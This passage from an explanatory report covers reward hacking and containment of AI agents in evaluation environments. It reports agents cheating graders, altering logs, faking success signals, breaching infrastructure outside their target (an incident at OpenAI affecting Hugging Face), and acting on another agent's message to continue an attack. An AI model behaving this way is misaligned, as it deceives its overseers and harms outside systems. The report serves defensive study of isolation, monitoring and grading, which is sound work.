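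Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are a better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. The spread depends on the model. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time.

### Building a tighter environment

The easiest improvement is to keep the grader and its files out of the agent's reach. One safe way to grade is to stop the agent's processes, then copy out only the files it was supposed to change, then test them in a new container without a network connection. Ghosh's system follows much of this procedure. It also keeps a signed record of tool calls outside the sandbox, which protects the evidence from agents that try to alter logs or deceive graders.

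Moving the tests to a new container is not enough if the grader relies on what the submitted code reports. Some of Ghosh's scripted attacks ended the test program early with a signal that meant success. The grader should instead send inputs to the submitted code and compare the outputs in a separate process that the code can't change.

Even a trustworthy record has to be checked well to catch cheating. In Ghosh's first large study, a language model that read the record found all 55 cheats, while fixed rules that looked for signs such as edited tests found only 27.

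Developers can also give each run its own password and its own copy of any service that agents can write to. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of recent security incidents, argues that communication becomes risky when it crosses between runs, persists, escapes auditing, or can pass on programs and privileges. Deleting the service copy and its password after each run keeps communication from persisting or crossing between runs. Separate passwords also let staff see which agent made a request.

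Giving every run its own full copy of a package service may be expensive. A cheaper option is one shared store that the developer fills in advance and agents can only read. Filling the store on demand would be less secure, because one agent's downloads could leave traces that another agent notices, as happened at OpenAI.

The safest starting point for network traffic is to block every outside connection and then allow only those a task needs. The controls should sit outside the sandbox, where an agent that gains root access can't change them. They must also cover searches and downloads that a permitted service makes for the agent.

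Agents that need to read web pages can use stored copies. The developer can delete pages that contain answers, every run uses the same material, and forms that agents submit reach nobody. But it is hard to predict which pages an honest agent will need. A cache that fetches missing pages from the live web solves this problem but gives agents a route to the internet again. Simulated websites avoid the live web entirely, but someone has to build them, and they may behave differently from real ones.

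### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by combining several of these measures. It removed the package service, restricted web access, and added separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster. OpenAI designed the outer controls so that a compromised service can't change its own network limits. Lower-risk tasks can fetch live pages if OpenAI approves them case by case.

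Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each layer and the chances are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of getting past both. If the same software flaw opens both, the chance is still 1%. OpenAI is therefore using its own models to attack its research systems and look for weaknesses in the controls.

According to its August summary, OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, which now covers the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of that incident, so this was an easier test than detecting something new.

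OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, because some agents in July treated a message from another agent as permission to continue the attack.

The largest reported improvement came from changing the harness and the instructions. One version of ExploitGym tracks attacks outside the assigned target. Replacing its simple research prompts with the production harness and system prompt from ChatGPT, or with those from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, cut such attacks by more than 99%.

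OpenAI calls the Codex result preliminary and says that the behaviour "can" fall this much, so the figures may describe a favourable case. It gives the ratios without the underlying rates. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Ghosh's results with one-sentence warnings support METR's view that prompts affect cheating rates, but the weaker results from *ImpossibleBench* and *BAITBENCH* suggest that the effect may not carry over to other tasks. OpenAI's test measured only attacks on infrastructure, so it would not have counted an agent that stayed within its target but cheated by submitting a calculated flag.

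Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small for a very large test. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside infrastructure with the simple prompt, or 1,000 agents. A hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.05%, or about ten agents. The chance that at least one agent attacks would still be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20,000 ≈ 99.995%

If agents can share what they find, a single agent that discovers a hack may be enough to spread it to the others. A better prompt therefore can't replace limits on the network and on shared services.

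### What restrictions cost

Honest agents rarely need leftover answers, grading files or shared passwords, so removing these does little harm. Network access is harder to remove. Even on Ghosh's short programming problems, some agents tried to download a standard mathematics library and could not. Installing such libraries in advance solves this, but if a developer misses one, agents may be unable to do the task as intended, which can itself lead them to look for other routes to reward.

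Restrictions also make a test less realistic. A programmer can normally read documentation, install software and see the tests. An agent that can't do these things is doing a different job, so its score may be a poor guide to its performance at work. For example, hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* prevented cheating but also made capable agents look worse. Anthropic accepted a similar loss of realism when it ended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

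A sealed environment could also make it obvious to a model that it is being tested. In Ghosh's ordinary runs, a model remarked that the task looked like a test or benchmark in only one of 570 transcripts. The transcripts did not include the models' hidden reasoning, so more models may have noticed without mentioning it.

Some restrictions leave dangerous abilities unmeasured. Suppose a model completes 40% of hacking tasks with the simple prompts and disabled filters that OpenAI used in July, but only 25% with the production harness, because it refuses some tasks and stops early on others. The lower figure describes how the product normally behaves, but it understates what someone could do with the same model after removing the safeguards.

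Developers can measure how much closing routes reduces hacking, and what drawbacks it has, by running each test twice, once with production settings and once with the safeguards off. The second run needs the strictest isolation because it places the fewest other restraints on the model.

The engineering costs can be high. OpenAI says its response required substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Some of this work went into investigating the incident and preparing for Astra, so isolation alone would have required less. By contrast, Ghosh spent $318 on model access for all his experiments, which used short tasks and controls covering one computer per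 agent.

Checking whether a repair works becomes more expensive as exploits become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a developer needs about 170 runs of each version of the environment. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports for frontier models, the first comparison would cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000 and the second $47,000 to $470,000.
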